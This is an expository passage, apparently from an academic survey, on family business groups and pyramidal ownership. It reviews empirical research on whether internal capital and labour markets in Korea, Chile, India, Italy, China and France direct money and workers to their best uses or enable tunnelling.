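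The defence therefore does not need a large wedge. A family can finance new companies because it controls the existing ones and has access to their retained cash, and the size of the wedge depends on how much outside money a new company needs. Having financed new companies does not by itself justify a large wedge, since the group might have financed them with a small one.

However, minority shareholders can get an unfair deal even when the wedge is narrow. When A has 90 in cash, its minority shareholders start with a claim on 45 and end up with 34. They lose 11, just as they did when the family's stake was 11.5%. Their loss depends on how much of A they own and how bad an investment B is for shareholders.

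The size of the stake matters more if diversion is wasteful, as it usually is. A family may have to sell a building at a poor price to a front company, or pay lawyers to hide the sale. In a second version of the model, the family loses more to such waste the more it diverts. A larger stake in B reduces the family's gain from diverting, because it would partly be taking from itself. Outside investors pay more for B if they expect less diversion, so the family wants to keep as large a stake as it can while still raising the money.

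This version offers another explanation for why researchers often find more diversion in companies at the bottom of pyramids. Those researchers blame the pyramid, but Almeida and Wolfenzon argue that families put companies into pyramids when those companies are expensive, unprofitable or badly protected by the law, and that such companies would suffer heavy diversion under any owner. A's cash lets the family sell fewer shares in such a company, so it keeps a larger stake and diverts less than it would under direct ownership. If Almeida and Wolfenzon are right, forcing the family to own the company directly would increase diversion.

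In several countries, the wedge in pyramids is in fact quite narrow:

- In Chile, controlling shareholders had a claim on 57% of the profits of their group companies on average, more than they needed for control.
- In Canada, the average controlling shareholder of a company in a pyramid had 42% of the votes and 32% of the profits.
- In Germany, Franks and Mayer asked whether pyramids lifted owners over the thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75% of the votes that matter for control. An owner with 70% of the votes and 55% of the profits, for example, would have had the same power with a direct stake of 55%. This was true of 69% of the companies in pyramids.

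Almeida and Wolfenzon collected these studies to support their own explanation, and the data below show that chaebol families have a much smaller share of the profits. But the studies do show that a pyramid need not have a wide wedge.

### Why B is a separate company

None of this explains why B has shareholders of its own. A could keep B as a division and raise the money by selling more of its own shares. Almeida and Wolfenzon suggest that the family will sell shares in whichever company is harder to divert from, because buyers will pay more for them. If B's business is more transparent than A's, it makes sense to sell shares in B.

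Transparency varies more between industries than within one. The model therefore predicts that a family will set up a separate company when it enters a new industry, but will often use an existing company to expand within the same industry. This prediction fits the common picture of a group with a cement maker, an insurer and a hotel chain, though Almeida and Wolfenzon knew of no systematic evidence for it. The family also has simpler reasons to keep B separate, such as being able to let it go bankrupt alone.

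### Too much cash

So far B has had a fixed size. If the family can choose the size, a pyramid gives it a reason to build too much. Suppose that investing one more unit in B would bring in only 0.80, wasting 0.20. The family diverts 40% of the 0.80, which is 0.32, and owns half of the remaining 0.48 through A. It receives 0.56 in total and bears only half the cost, or 0.50, so it makes the investment. A's minority shareholders pay the other 0.50 and get back 0.24. Outsiders who buy shares in B pay a fair price for them, so they do not affect the calculation. With these numbers, the family would keep investing until an extra unit brought in only about 0.71.

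The family can do this only if it can raise more than B needs at its best size. The danger is greatest when A holds a lot of cash and B offers little to its shareholders. Almeida and Wolfenzon compare this to the free cash flow problem in ordinary companies, whose managers tend to spend spare cash badly when they have no good use for it. Here, a ban on pyramids could increase the total value that B creates, including private benefits.

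This qualifies the lesson about cash. Retained cash lets a family build a useful company that nobody else could finance, but a family with too much cash will also build projects that aren't worth building. The defence is most convincing when a group has little more money than it needs to finance the useful ones.

### Korean families and the companies they bought

Chaebol are an unusually good test because South Korea's competition authority makes them report who owns every company in the group, including unlisted ones. *The structure and formation of business groups* (Almeida, Park and colleagues, 2010) used these reports to study 47 family groups with 1,085 companies between 1998 and 2004. In the median company, the family had a claim on only 13% of the profits, while the family and its other companies together held 68% of the votes.

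They measured each company's position by the average number of steps between it and the family. A company that the family owns directly has a position of 1, and one that it owns entirely through another company has a position of 2. The median position was 2.06, so the typical Korean pyramid is not tall. A few old and large companies, which they call central firms, hold the stakes through which the family controls many smaller and younger ones.

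Companies lower in these pyramids were less profitable. Families may have drained them (tunnelling), or may have put unprofitable companies there in the first place, as the model predicts. To separate the two explanations, Almeida and colleagues used data on 163 companies that had just joined a chaebol, covering their profits before they joined. A family could hardly have drained a company before controlling it, so low profits from that time cannot result from the company's place in the group.

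Companies that were less profitable before they joined ended up lower in the pyramid. When profits relative to assets were 12 percentage points lower, a company's position was about 0.18 further down, or roughly a fifth of the usual variation between companies. Sixteen of the new companies had belonged to another chaebol, which might have drained their profits, but leaving them out did not change the result. The companies placed in pyramids did not become less profitable or cut their dividends in the year after they joined.

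The prices that families paid provide similar evidence. Families tended to buy a company through a pyramid when the chaebol paid a high price relative to the book value of the company's equity, and to own it directly when the price was low. A high price may also reflect good growth prospects, but the pattern remained, though only weakly significant, when Almeida and colleagues allowed for the company's industry and group. They found much less support for another prediction, that companies with few assets to offer as collateral should go into pyramids. Those results were mostly in the predicted direction but too imprecise to settle the question.

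This is good evidence that families choose which companies go into a pyramid, but weaker evidence that they do not tunnel. One year is a short time in which to take much money out of a company, and a family that hides diversion well may leave no trace of it in the accounts. Selection can also harm minority shareholders, because those in a central firm lose immediately if the family uses the firm's money to buy an overpriced company. Investors seem to expect this. Tobin's Q, which is a company's market value divided by the replacement cost of its assets (in practice, usually their book value), was about 4.5% to 6.5% lower in a typical central firm than in a company that held no important stakes in others. The discount was larger for central firms that had made more acquisitions.

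The Korean results also do not show that the pyramids were efficient. In the model, B creates value because nobody else could have built it. But many of the companies in the Korean study already existed, and a chaebol does not add a factory to the economy by buying an existing one at a high price.

### New companies

New companies are a better test of efficiency. Bena and Ortiz-Molina (2013), in *Pyramidal ownership and the creation of new firms*, found that parent companies funded new firms that needed a lot of investment and could not promise outsiders enough of their future cash flow. The model predicts a pyramid under these conditions. The pattern appeared in many countries and held whether the parent was a business group or a smaller organisation. Apparently any company with spare cash can fund such firms, so the finding supports the case for pyramids more than the case for very large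 groups.

Masulis, Pham and Zein (2017), in *Why Do Family Business Groups Expand by Creating New Public Firms?*, found something similar among companies before they go public. Using data from 44 countries, they concluded that groups fund companies with hard-to-finance projects until those companies can sell shares to the public. On this account, group money helps new companies reach the stock market rather than simply replacing it.

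But some pyramids were built from the bottom up. Chile had no pyramids in 1970. They appeared in the 1990s, when the controlling shareholders of privatised companies listed new companies that held shares in the privatised ones. Retained cash in the top company cannot explain these pyramids, because that company was added last. Selling shares in a holding company does raise money without giving up control, as the traditional explanation would predict.

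### Evidence from 45 countries

The broadest test is the earlier study by Masulis and colleagues, which covered 951 family groups with 3,007 listed companies. They found a link between pyramids and scarce capital whether they measured scarcity by low savings, small institutional investors or unstable politics. The link was much weaker for horizontal groups. We would expect this pattern if families build pyramids to make the most of limited cash.

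Another result from Masulis and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the model. In the model, outsiders hold back their money because they fear diversion, so pyramids should be more common where the law protects investors badly. Masulis and colleagues found no significant relationship between investor protection and the number of family groups. One possible reason is that the relationship is not a straight line, as in the table above, where the family builds a pyramid at 40% diversion but cannot build one at 60%. Masulis and colleagues suggest instead that weak protection may encourage groups mainly by reducing the supply of capital, which they measured separately. Either way, the cross-country evidence supports the general claim about missing finance better than it supports Almeida and Wolfenzon's explanation of why finance is missing.

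Differences within each pyramid fit the model better. Companies at the bottom were younger and riskier than those at the top, and invested more. They also had a higher Tobin's Q, although the family had a smaller claim on their profits. If a wide wedge were the main influence on a company's value, we would expect their Q to be lower.

The worked example shows how this can happen. A spends 40 on a stake in B that is worth 18 to A's shareholders, so if A owns nothing else, its Q is 0.45. B costs 100 and is worth 78 to its shareholders, so its Q is 0.78. B, at the bottom of the pyramid, looks healthier than A because A has subsidised it. An entrepreneur who raised the whole 100 from outsiders would need a Q of at least 1. Masulis and colleagues found that group companies had a lower Q than similar companies outside groups, except at the bottom of pyramids, where the difference disappeared.

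They also compared the family's cash-flow rights in a company with the stake that the family and its other companies held directly, a rough measure of how much of the group's own money went into the company. Value rose with the direct stake but not with the cash-flow rights. Group companies were worth less where families had widened the wedge with dual-class shares or cross-shareholdings, which bring in little or no new money. Families may be more likely to use these devices in companies that are already weak, so the devices may not have caused the lower value. But the pattern is consistent with investors marking down a company for a wedge unless it comes with money for the company.

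## Do groups move money to where it is most useful?

A group invests money when it starts or buys a company, and it can keep moving money between its companies afterwards. They lend to one another, buy one another's shares and pay dividends to the companies that own them. These flows form an *internal capital market*. If the defence of groups is right, the money should go to the companies that can make best use of it. But the family may favour the companies in which it owns the most, and the managers of failing companies will argue hard for money.

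### How a family can pick winners

In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, Stein (1997) explained why a headquarters might allocate money better than a bank, even if it cannot raise more money. Stein was writing about conglomerates, but the argument also applies to a family that controls a group.

Suppose a cement maker and a chemicals company can each borrow 50, the most their own plants will secure. Every 1 invested in cement returns 1.10, and every 1 invested in chemicals returns 1.50, for up to 100 invested. If the companies are independent, each invests its own 50, and together they get back 55 + 75 = 130. A family that controls both can have each borrow 50 and invest all 100 in chemicals, which returns 150. Stein calls this *winner-picking*.

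The family can order the cement maker to borrow the money and pass it to the chemicals company. A bank that spotted the same opportunity could not do this. If it turned the cement maker away, the cement maker would go to another bank, and the chemicals company would still have security for only 50. The family also has a reason to learn more about the companies than a bank would, because it can act on what it learns. If it works out that a kiln ought to close, it can close the kiln and keep part of the gain, whereas a banker could only recommend closing it.

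A family does not have to be selfless to move money to where it is most useful. Scharfstein and Stein argue in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* that people who run companies may want large ones, but would still prefer a more valuable company to a less valuable one of the same size.

Stein concluded from the model that an internal capital market may work better when headquarters oversees a small, focused set of projects than when it oversees, for example, a cement maker, an insurer and a hotel chain. Headquarters only has to rank projects to choose which to fund, and it is easier to rank two cement plants than a cement plant and a hotel. But two cement plants will probably run short of money in the same slump, leaving neither able to fund the other.

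### What the lender's shareholders get

Unlike a conglomerate's cement division, a cement maker in a business group may have thousands of its own shareholders. Whether they gain when the group moves money to its most promising companies depends on the terms of the transfer.

In the example, the cement maker could earn 10% by investing the 50 itself, and the chemicals company can earn 50% on it. If the cement maker lends the money at any rate between 10% and 50%, the shareholders of both companies gain. If it charges no interest, the total gain is the same, but the cement maker's shareholders are 5 worse off than if it had invested in cement, so an interest-free loan can be both efficient and a form of tunnelling.

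The interest rate can also affect whether the money moves. Say the family has a claim on 60% of the cement maker's profits and only 10% of the chemicals company's. If the 50 stays in cement, the family's share of the proceeds is 33. If the cement maker lends it free of interest, the family gets 30 from the cement maker and 2.50 from the chemicals company, a total of 32.50, so it will keep the money in cement. At 30% interest its share rises to 39 + 1 = 40, so it will make the loan. A rule that loans between related companies must carry a market interest rate protects outside shareholders, and in cases like this one it also encourages the family to send money where it earns the most.

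### Why a loan inside the group is safer

An ordinary lender has little say over a borrower that keeps up its payments. A lender in the same group can rely on the family, which can replace the borrower's managers, cancel a project or sell a building before the money is gone. *How Do Internal Capital Markets Work?* (Buchuk, Larrain and colleagues, 2019) argues that this control makes an inside loan less risky than comparable market debt, and suggests that it may help explain why many emerging economies have hardly any market for the bonds of risky companies.

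Ownership links also make repayment easier. If a company lends to its parent and the parent does not repay, the company can withhold dividends from the parent. If the parent is the lender, the subsidiary's repayments go to the parent, as its dividends would have.

A loan is a cheaper way than a dividend to move money up a pyramid. If a parent owns half of a subsidiary and needs 100, the subsidiary has to pay 200 in dividends, because outside shareholders receive the other half, but it would have to lend only 100. This is useful in an emergency, but it also lets a controlling family take money without sharing it.

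### Why weak companies may get the money instead

Many observers of American conglomerates thought that headquarters let strong divisions subsidise weak ones, the opposite of winner-picking. Scharfstein and Stein looked for the cause among division managers, because a selfish chief executive has no obvious reason to prefer weak divisions.

In their model, each manager splits working time between running a division and looking attractive to other employers, for example by speaking at industry conferences. Managers enjoy perks and prestige in proportion to their division's output. Neglecting a strong division therefore costs its manager a lot, and neglecting a weak one costs very little, so the managers of weak divisions spend more time on self-promotion. Once they have done so, the chief executive has to offer them more to stay. A manager stays if

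*w* + *γθk*(*I*) ≥ *g*(*r*)

Here *w* is a cash payment and *θk*(*I*) is the division's output, which depends on its productivity *θ* and on the capital *I* invested in it. The manager enjoys a fraction *γ* of that output. The right side is the value of the manager's best outside job after the manager spends time *r* on self-promotion. The chief executive can keep the manager by raising either *w* or *I*.

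Suppose the manager of a weak steel division has an outside offer worth 12 and gets a benefit equal to a tenth of the division's output. With an investment of 20, the division produces 60, so staying is worth only 6 to the manager. The chief executive could pay the missing 6 in cash, or could raise the steel division's investment to 60, which would raise its output to 120 and the manager's benefit to 12. But the extra 40 would have to come from the phone division, whose output would fall by 80, leaving total output 20 lower.

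Investors would much rather pay 6 in cash than lose 20 of output to a wasteful subsidy. But a chief executive who enjoys only 5% of total output loses just 1 by choosing the subsidy, and keeps the 6 in cash for other purposes. Scharfstein and Stein conclude that such subsidies will be largest where divisions differ greatly in strength and the chief executive has weak incentives.

A family that owns most of every company will take the whole loss into account and pay the cash. But the typical chaebol family, with a claim on about 13% of a company's profits, has incentives closer to those of the hired chief executive. If so, a wide gap between the family's control and its share of profits can misdirect money even when the family takes nothing for itself.

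Both theories predict that the most money moves in groups whose companies have very different prospects, where picking winners can gain the most and bargaining can waste the most. This makes it difficult to test the theories against each other by looking at what kind of group moves the most money, so researchers have to find out which companies received it.

### Korea after the crash of 1997

The Asian financial crisis gave researchers a chance to test whether groups move money to where it is most useful. In December 1997 the interest rate on highly rated three-year corporate bonds in South Korea jumped from 14.1% to 24.3%, and in 1998 companies issued fewer than half as many bonds as the year before. Hardly anybody had seen the crisis coming, so families are unlikely to have rearranged their groups to prepare for it.

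Almeida, Kim and Kim (2015), in *Internal Capital Markets in Business Groups*, collected records of chaebol companies buying one another's shares. These purchases grew from about 1% of total chaebol assets in 1996–97 to 2.5% in 1998–99. After the Asian financial crisis, but not before it, the companies that received cash this way tended to be in industries with a high Tobin's Q, which economists use as a sign of good investment opportunities. A company received an extra 2.6% of its assets if its industry's Q was one standard deviation higher.

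To see whether the transfers made a difference, they compared chaebol companies with similar companies outside the chaebol. Almeida and Kim (2012), in a draft of the same title, explain the method in detail. For each of 107 chaebol companies, they searched 434 others for the one in the same industry that was closest in size, Q, cash flow, cash holdings, debt and previous investment. The two sets were much alike, except that the chaebol companies were still larger.

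The table shows annual investment as a percentage of assets before and after the crisis.

| Comparison | Chaebol companies | Other companies | Difference in the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study, matched companies | 10.4 → 6.7 | 10.6 → 2.1 | 4.9 points |
| 2012 draft, matched companies | 10.4 → 7.2 | 10.8 → 2.1 | 5.6 points |
| 2012 draft, all other companies | fell by 3.1 | fell by 4.2 | not statistically significant |

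Chaebol companies cut their investment by about a third, while the matched companies nearly stopped investing. A second estimate, which corrects for imperfect matches, puts the advantage of belonging to a chaebol at 4.0% of assets in the published study. That is lower than the 6.7% in the draft but still large.

The last row of the table shows that chaebol companies did no better than other companies in general. Almeida and Kim point out that chaebol companies had more debt and less cash than most, and that companies with these features suffered most in the crisis. Group membership protected chaebol companies, but they were also unusually exposed to the shock.

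But chaebol companies may have been exposed to the crisis because they belonged to a chaebol. A company that expects help from the rest of its group can keep little cash and borrow heavily. The matched comparison shows roughly what would have happened to a chaebol company that lost its group just before the crisis, not how it would have fared if it had never had a group and had saved accordingly.

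Almeida and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gap:

- If chaebol companies simply tended to invest more steadily, a gap should also appear at other times. There was none in normal years, or in the recession of 1992–93, when demand fell but credit kept flowing.
- If the government had steered money to the chaebol, their outside borrowing and share issues should have held up better than those of the matched companies. They did not.
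- If lenders had been more patient with indebted chaebol companies, the gap should disappear among companies with little debt. It remained.

The smaller fall in chaebol investment came mainly from groups with plenty of cash, as one would expect if the companies were financing each other. In the draft, the more diversified chaebol also cut investment less than the focused ones. This counts against Stein's suggestion that a narrow range of businesses works best, at least when the main difficulty is finding a company with spare cash.

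The money also seems to have been used well. Chaebol companies in industries with above-median Q barely reduced their investment, by 0.06% of assets on average, while chaebol companies in other industries cut theirs by 5.7%. The matched companies showed no similar tendency to protect investment where opportunities were best. Chaebol companies were more profitable than their matches after the crisis, and their share prices fell less. In the draft, their shares lost 36.7% in the weeks around the crash, compared with 47.8% for the matched companies.

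### The same groups before the crisis

Lee, Park and Shin (2005) are much more critical of the chaebol in *The Very Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets*. They followed listed Korean companies from 1991 to 2000 and counted the thirty largest groups as chaebol. Before the 1997 financial crisis, chaebol companies that earned less invested more. A company's investment also rose when other companies in its group took in more cash, mainly if it was doing badly itself. Lee and colleagues conclude that healthy companies were subsidising weak ones. After the crisis the subsidy disappeared, and companies with higher earnings invested more.

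The two studies agree about the years before the crisis more than their titles suggest. Almeida and colleagues found no sign that chaebol sent money to their best companies in 1996–97, and Lee and colleagues, whose data start in 1991, found that chaebol sent money to their worst companies. Both teams think chaebol allocated money better after the crisis.

The two studies disagree about what improved. Almeida and colleagues found that more money moved between group companies after the crisis, and that it went to those with better prospects. Lee and colleagues found that a company's investment no longer depended on the cash flow of other companies in its group, and that chaebol companies with a higher Q did not invest more at any point in the decade.

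Measurement may explain some of this. Lee and colleagues inferred transfers from how one company's investment moved with the earnings of the others. If a chaebol company used savings to buy a sister company's shares, the transfer would not show up in that year's earnings. Lee and colleagues also used each company's market value to measure its opportunities, but a chaebol company's share price partly reflects what investors expect the family to take out of the company. Almeida and colleagues used the Q of a whole industry, which depends less on any one family.

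But measurement does not explain everything. Almeida and Kim used the same indirect method in their draft and found that a chaebol company's investment did depend on the cash flow of its sister companies after the crisis. Choi, Han and Lee (2017), in *Investment and Cash Flows in Internal Capital Markets*, also concluded that chaebol internal markets were active and at least partly efficient after the crisis. They found that companies with audit committees made better investment decisions. On balance, the evidence supports Almeida and colleagues' view that money still moved between group companies, though the results clearly depend on which companies and years are studied.

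The change in behaviour probably has to do with the end of cheap credit. For decades the Korean government had banks lend cheaply to large exporters, and many people expected it to rescue any big borrower that failed. A family that can borrow cheaply for every company doesn't have to choose between them, and Lee and colleagues cite evidence that chaebol owners cared more about size than profit. Once credit became scarce, a group that wanted to support a failing shipyard had to take the money from, say, a promising electronics company.

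Lee and colleagues instead emphasise that banks and markets began to discipline the chaebol after the crisis. On that reading, groups allocated money better because an outside institution had improved, not because they were replacing a missing one. The two explanations have opposite implications for the defence of groups, but they are hard to separate in the Korean data because both changes happened at once.

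### Who lends to whom in Chile

Listed companies in Chile must report what they lend to and borrow from related companies, so researchers can study individual loans. These loans must carry interest rates comparable to market rates.

Buchuk, Larrain and colleagues (2014), in *The internal capital markets of business groups*, used such reports from 1990 to 2009. Companies that borrowed inside their group invested more than other companies and earned a higher return on equity. But controlling shareholders tended to have larger cash-flow rights in the borrowers than in the lenders. One would expect this if families were moving money from companies whose profits they share with many outsiders to companies whose profits they mostly keep.

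Yet Buchuk and colleagues found no robust evidence that minority shareholders lost money on the loans. They credit Chile's strict regulation and disclosure requirements, which seems plausible. If the borrower pays a proper interest rate, the lender's shareholders get a fair return, whichever company the family favours. The rules therefore seem to limit the harm to minority shareholders, though the family may still choose borrowers partly for its own benefit.

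The 2019 study followed 22 groups, which included about 80 listed and 1,000 private companies, through the world recession of 2008–09. The shock came from abroad. In a few months, the extra interest that risky Chilean companies paid on their bonds rose by almost three percentage points. The number of loans between group companies increased sharply in 2009. Most of the new loans were short-term, and by 2013 lending was back to its earlier level. Unlike the Korean families, the families in this study did not buy more shares in their own companies during the recession.

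To find out which companies handled the money, Buchuk and colleagues measured how central each company was by how often it lay on the shortest ownership path between two others. If a holding company owns both a winery and a glassmaker, any path between the two runs through the holding company, so it is central. The most central companies increased both their lending and their borrowing more than the rest. Because lending and borrowing rose together, these companies were passing money on, as Stein's headquarters does, rather than supplying more on balance.

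Size, debt and profitability did not explain why central companies had this role, and none of these companies was a bank. Buchuk and colleagues conclude that the explanation was control over the companies on either side. They acknowledge that some unmeasured feature could make a company both central and an active lender. However, most Chilean pyramids date from the 1980s, so families did not build them to prepare for this recession.

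The direction of the loans is somewhat reassuring for outside shareholders. Of 6,079 loans between 2001 and 2013, 41% went down the chain of control, 29% went up and 30% went sideways. A family that used loans to drain its companies would mostly send them up, towards the companies where its share of the profits is largest. But these percentages count loans rather than money, and a few large loans could matter more than many small ones. The reports also omit loans between two private companies and loans repaid within the year.

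Borrowers had a higher Q than lenders and tended to be small companies with little cash. Over the five years after the recession, their return on assets averaged 3.8 percentage points higher than that of matched companies outside groups. This is a large difference, but the loans may not have caused it. A family that is good at judging companies will lend to those that were going to do well anyway, and matching on published accounts cannot control for what the family knows beyond those accounts. The difference is therefore stronger evidence that families chose well than that their money made the companies profitable.

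### Rescues in India and Italy

Much of the money that moves inside groups goes to companies in trouble. Gopalan, Nanda and Seru showed in 2007 that Indian groups use loans to support their financially weaker companies. They also found that groups had a reason to do so, because after the first bankruptcy in a group, the other companies raised less outside finance, invested less, earned less and became more likely to go bankrupt themselves.

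Lenders seem to judge a whole group by the failure of one of its companies. A healthy company may therefore gain by rescuing a failing one in its group, even if it never gets the money back, and its minority shareholders may gain too. But the rescue protects the group's credit whether or not the rescued company is worth saving, so it is not the same as winner-picking, which directs money to the best investments.

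Italy is not an emerging market, but its banks were in deep trouble after 2008 and its courts were slow to enforce debts. *Internal Capital Markets in Times of Crisis* (Santioni, Schiantarelli and Strahan, 2019) uses data on both the transfers inside Italian groups and the health of each company's banks. Group companies were about 6 percentage points more likely than unaffiliated ones to survive from 2006 to 2013. When its bank's loan losses were one standard deviation higher, a typical unaffiliated company's chance of failing within a year rose by 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.23 points for a group company.

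A group company was more likely to survive when its sister companies had more cash coming in, and transfers were larger among companies whose banks were in worse shape. Better management could explain the higher survival rate, but it does not easily explain these two findings. Money typically went from one subsidiary up to the parent and then down to another. The pattern was the same in Chile, and it suggests that the owner at the top decides where the money goes.

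Santioni and colleagues say they cannot fully assess whether the transfers merely delayed the failure of bad companies. But they found that companies with better sales growth received more money, which they take as a sign that the transfers were efficient on average.

A later Indian study, *Indirect Evergreening Using Related Parties* (Kashyap, Mahapatro and Tantri, 2022), found that weak banks used groups to hide bad loans. If a bank stopped lending to an insolvent borrower, it would have to admit a loss. Instead, it lends to another company in the same group, which passes the money to the insolvent one. Auditors are less likely to notice this than a new loan to the insolvent company. Interest rates, investment and later defaults all pointed to concealment, and Kashyap and colleagues think it unlikely that these were genuine rescues by stronger companies. The internal capital market moved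 money to a company that no informed lender would have financed.

Khanna and Yafeh looked across emerging markets for evidence that group companies regularly insure one another, which might make their profits steadier than those of stand-alone firms. They found only weak evidence of this in general. Their finding does not contradict the studies of rescues, because an emergency loan can keep a company in business without changing its operating profit, and a family may help only when bankruptcy is close. But it makes it hard to argue that groups exist mainly to smooth out ordinary changes in profit.

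### Private and state groups in China

The family or official who controls a group decides what counts as a good use of its money. Private and state groups in China can be usefully compared because they have a similar legal form but answer to different people. Since 2004, companies listed in China have had to disclose their dealings with related companies, including loans and cash advances.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *State Capitalism vs. Private Enterprise*, used these disclosures to study 211 state groups and 76 private ones between 2004 and 2013. For each listed company, they calculated how much money it received from its group in a year, minus what it gave, as a share of its assets. They then estimated

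net money received = *β* × (Q at the start of the year) + other influences

A positive *β* means that money goes to companies with better opportunities. Each company is compared only with others in the same group and year, because a group can choose only among the companies it has. One group's best prospect may be worse than another group's worst, and the first group may still be right to finance it.

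*β* was positive in private groups but negative in state groups, which means that the state groups moved money from companies with good prospects to companies with poor ones. This effect was strongest in the favoured groups known as the "national team", which had the easiest access to outside credit. As in Korea before 1997, groups were most likely to misallocate money where credit was cheap.

The chairmen of state groups had a career incentive to support big, struggling employers, because the Communist Party wanted to avoid unrest and promoted chairmen who avoided large job losses. They gave this support especially where unemployment was high and when many young men were entering the local labour market. The distortion was greatest when a chairman was up for promotion. It stopped once he was too old for promotion, and it shrank after crackdowns on corruption in the province.

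These transfers' link to promotions and corruption suggests that chairmen were partly serving themselves, though a state might defend some of the transfers as a substitute for unemployment insurance, another missing institution. Either way, minority shareholders in the state companies lost money. State groups took less from companies with good prospects when outside investors had more influence over those companies.

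This is one of the clearest results on internal capital markets, although the Q of unlisted companies is unknown, and listed companies held only about a third of the average state group's assets. Both kinds of group have the same power to move money between companies. That power may be valuable where there is no outside market, but the lack of a market doesn't determine how the people in control use it.

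### Ordinary years

The best evidence for winner-picking comes from periods when outside credit was scarce. In Korea the advantage was absent in normal years, and in Chile the extra loans disappeared within a few years of the recession. In Italy the transfers grew as the banks weakened. These findings do not show that an internal market allocates money better than a working bank or stock market.

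The Chinese study also covers ordinary years, as does some broader evidence. Fu and Kim (2025), in *Business Group Affiliation and Investment Efficiency*, found that group companies in an international sample were less prone than stand-alone firms to invest too much or too little. Internal finance mattered more in countries with less developed capital markets and tighter limits on outside finance, as the idea of institutional voids predicts. The benefit was also larger for companies in the lower layers of pyramids, where families tend to put the companies that outsiders are least willing to finance.

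This is the most direct support for the defence outside a crisis. But families choose which companies to own, so comparing those companies with stand-alone firms cannot completely separate the effect of the group from that choice. Good decisions inside groups can also leave less money for firms outside them. Naaraayanan and Wolfenzon found in *Business Group Spillovers* that when a large highway project created new opportunities, banks gave preference to group companies, and stand-alone firms responded less in areas with many groups.

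Even if internal markets were useful only in crises, they could still be worth having, just as insurance is worth having in years without a fire. Their cost would include whatever a family wastes or takes between crises. According to Lee and colleagues, this is when the waste occurred in Korea.

### Groups that have to report

Researchers can trace money inside a group only if it is recorded, and the rules that require those records may also improve how groups behave. Chile is the clearest case. Its listed companies must name the related companies they lend to and charge them a market rate, and the law has restricted lending between banks and related companies since the 1980s. The absence of clear losses for Chilean minority shareholders may therefore be weak evidence about countries where a family can lend its companies' money privately and on any terms. Buchuk and colleagues cite other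 researchers who found that loans between related companies were a means of tunnelling in Mexico and China.

The Korean and Italian findings depend less on disclosure rules because they concern how much companies invested and whether they survived, not whether the lenders' shareholders received a fair price. A transfer can help keep a good factory open whatever the disclosure rules are.

Disclosure does not always lead to better choices either. Chinese state groups had to report their transfers under the same listing rules as private groups, and they still moved money from their better companies to their worse ones. Publicity may restrain a family that has to sell shares to outsiders again, but it affects the chairman of a state group less because his next job depends on the Party.

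## Do groups move people where hiring and firing are costly?

A business group can move workers as well as money among its companies. For example, a family with a cement maker and a hotel chain can transfer an engineer from one to the other. This movement of workers is the group's *internal labour market*.

### Why sister companies come first

Hiring a stranger is slow and risky because a company has to advertise, interview and train, and it may take months to find out whether a new engineer is any good. If the engineer comes from a sister company, managers there already know. Dismissing people can also be costly, because of severance pay, legal procedures and disputes with unions. A stand-alone firm with too many workers has to bear these costs or keep people it doesn't need, whereas a group can offer them jobs at another of its companies. A worker who accepts has left voluntarily, so the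 group usually avoids the severance pay.

*Exploiting Growth Opportunities* (Cestone, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) presents a simple model of this. Suppose a worker earns 30 a year and costs another 10 to hire from outside. A large competitor of the group's cement maker closes, so one more worker at the cement maker would bring in 46, and each worker it adds lowers that figure by 1. At the group's hotels, one more worker brings in 30, and each worker who leaves raises that figure by 1.

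A stand-alone cement maker would hire 6 people, because a new recruit costs 40 and a seventh would bring in no more than that. The group can instead move 8 people from its hotels to the cement maker. A worker then brings in 38 in either business, so it isn't worth paying 40 to hire someone from outside. The cement maker grows more than a stand-alone firm would, and the group pays no hiring costs.

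Suppose that only 3 of the hotel workers have the right skills and live close enough. The group moves those 3 and hires 3 from outside. The cement maker grows by 6, as a stand-alone firm would, but the group saves 30 in hiring costs. Another worker would now bring in 40 in cement and only 33 in the hotels, so the group would gain 7 a year if it could move one more person. The model therefore predicts that a growing group company will first take workers from its sister companies, choosing the least productive ones, and will grow more if those companies have many suitable workers nearby.

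Moving people between group companies has an advantage over moving money. A healthy company that lends to a struggling affiliate takes a risk for the affiliate's benefit, but it may itself benefit from taking on the affiliate's staff if it was about to hire anyway.

### Why raw flows prove little

Between 2002 and 2010, about 800,000 people a year in France moved from another firm to a company in a business group. About 200,000 of them, or a quarter, came from another company in the same group, although the average group employed only 0.005% of the country's workers. But if a group owns three factories in one town that all employ welders, welders would move between them even if the factories had different owners.

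To allow for this, Cestone and colleagues compared people making the same kind of move. Suppose 100 accountants leave a company's sister firms for other accounting jobs in the same city, and the company hires 8 of them. Of 10,000 accountants who make the same move from unrelated firms, it hires 1. The excess probability of moving within the group is then about 8 percentage points. The table shows the averages they found.

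| Workers compared | Excess probability, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Everyone who changed firms | about 5 |
| Moves within one local labour market | 6.3 |
| Moves between the same two occupations | 9.5 |
| Moves within one occupation | just above 7 |
| Same two occupations and same two places | about 10 |
| No change of occupation or place | about 8 |

So location and occupation do not explain why workers stay within a group. Promotion explains only part of it, since the excess of moves within the group remains among people who keep the same occupation. But the excess varies widely between companies, and only about a quarter of group companies had a positive one.

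Even this benchmark cannot show that moving within a group is easier. Two sister companies may use the same unusual machine, for example, which occupational codes would not record. Cestone and colleagues call these figures descriptive. The more convincing studies test whether worker flows between a company and its sister companies change after something happens to that company.

### Chile: top workers follow export prices

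The best evidence from an emerging market comes from Chile. In *The Internal Labor Markets of Business Groups*, Huneeus, Huneeus and colleagues (2021) found that workers moved more between sister companies than between unrelated ones, and that top workers' moves followed changes in international trade. In a draft of the same title, Huneeus, Huneeus and colleagues (2019) used unemployment-insurance records from 2004 to 2015 to follow workers in 29 groups, and defined top workers as the best-paid quarter of each company's staff.

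When workers left a group company for another firm, the average sister company that hired any of them took 11.5% of them, compared with 2.1% for the average unrelated company that hired any. The gap shrank to 4 percentage points after adjusting for differences between the companies, such as size and pay. For top workers, it was 5.8 points.

They then looked at world prices for the goods each company exported. Chile is too small to have much influence on these prices, so a company benefits from a rise it did not cause. When a company's export prices improved by one standard deviation relative to a sister company's, the share of the sister's departing top workers who joined the company rose by 3.2 percentage points more than it would have if the two were unrelated. The average share was 12.2%. Workers in the lowest-paid quarter showed no such response.

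Top workers who moved within the group after such a change saw their pay rise by nearly 7% more than people who moved to unrelated companies. The difference was about 5% after subtracting the raises of similar staff already at the new company. They also moved up the company's pay ranking, which suggests they were promoted.

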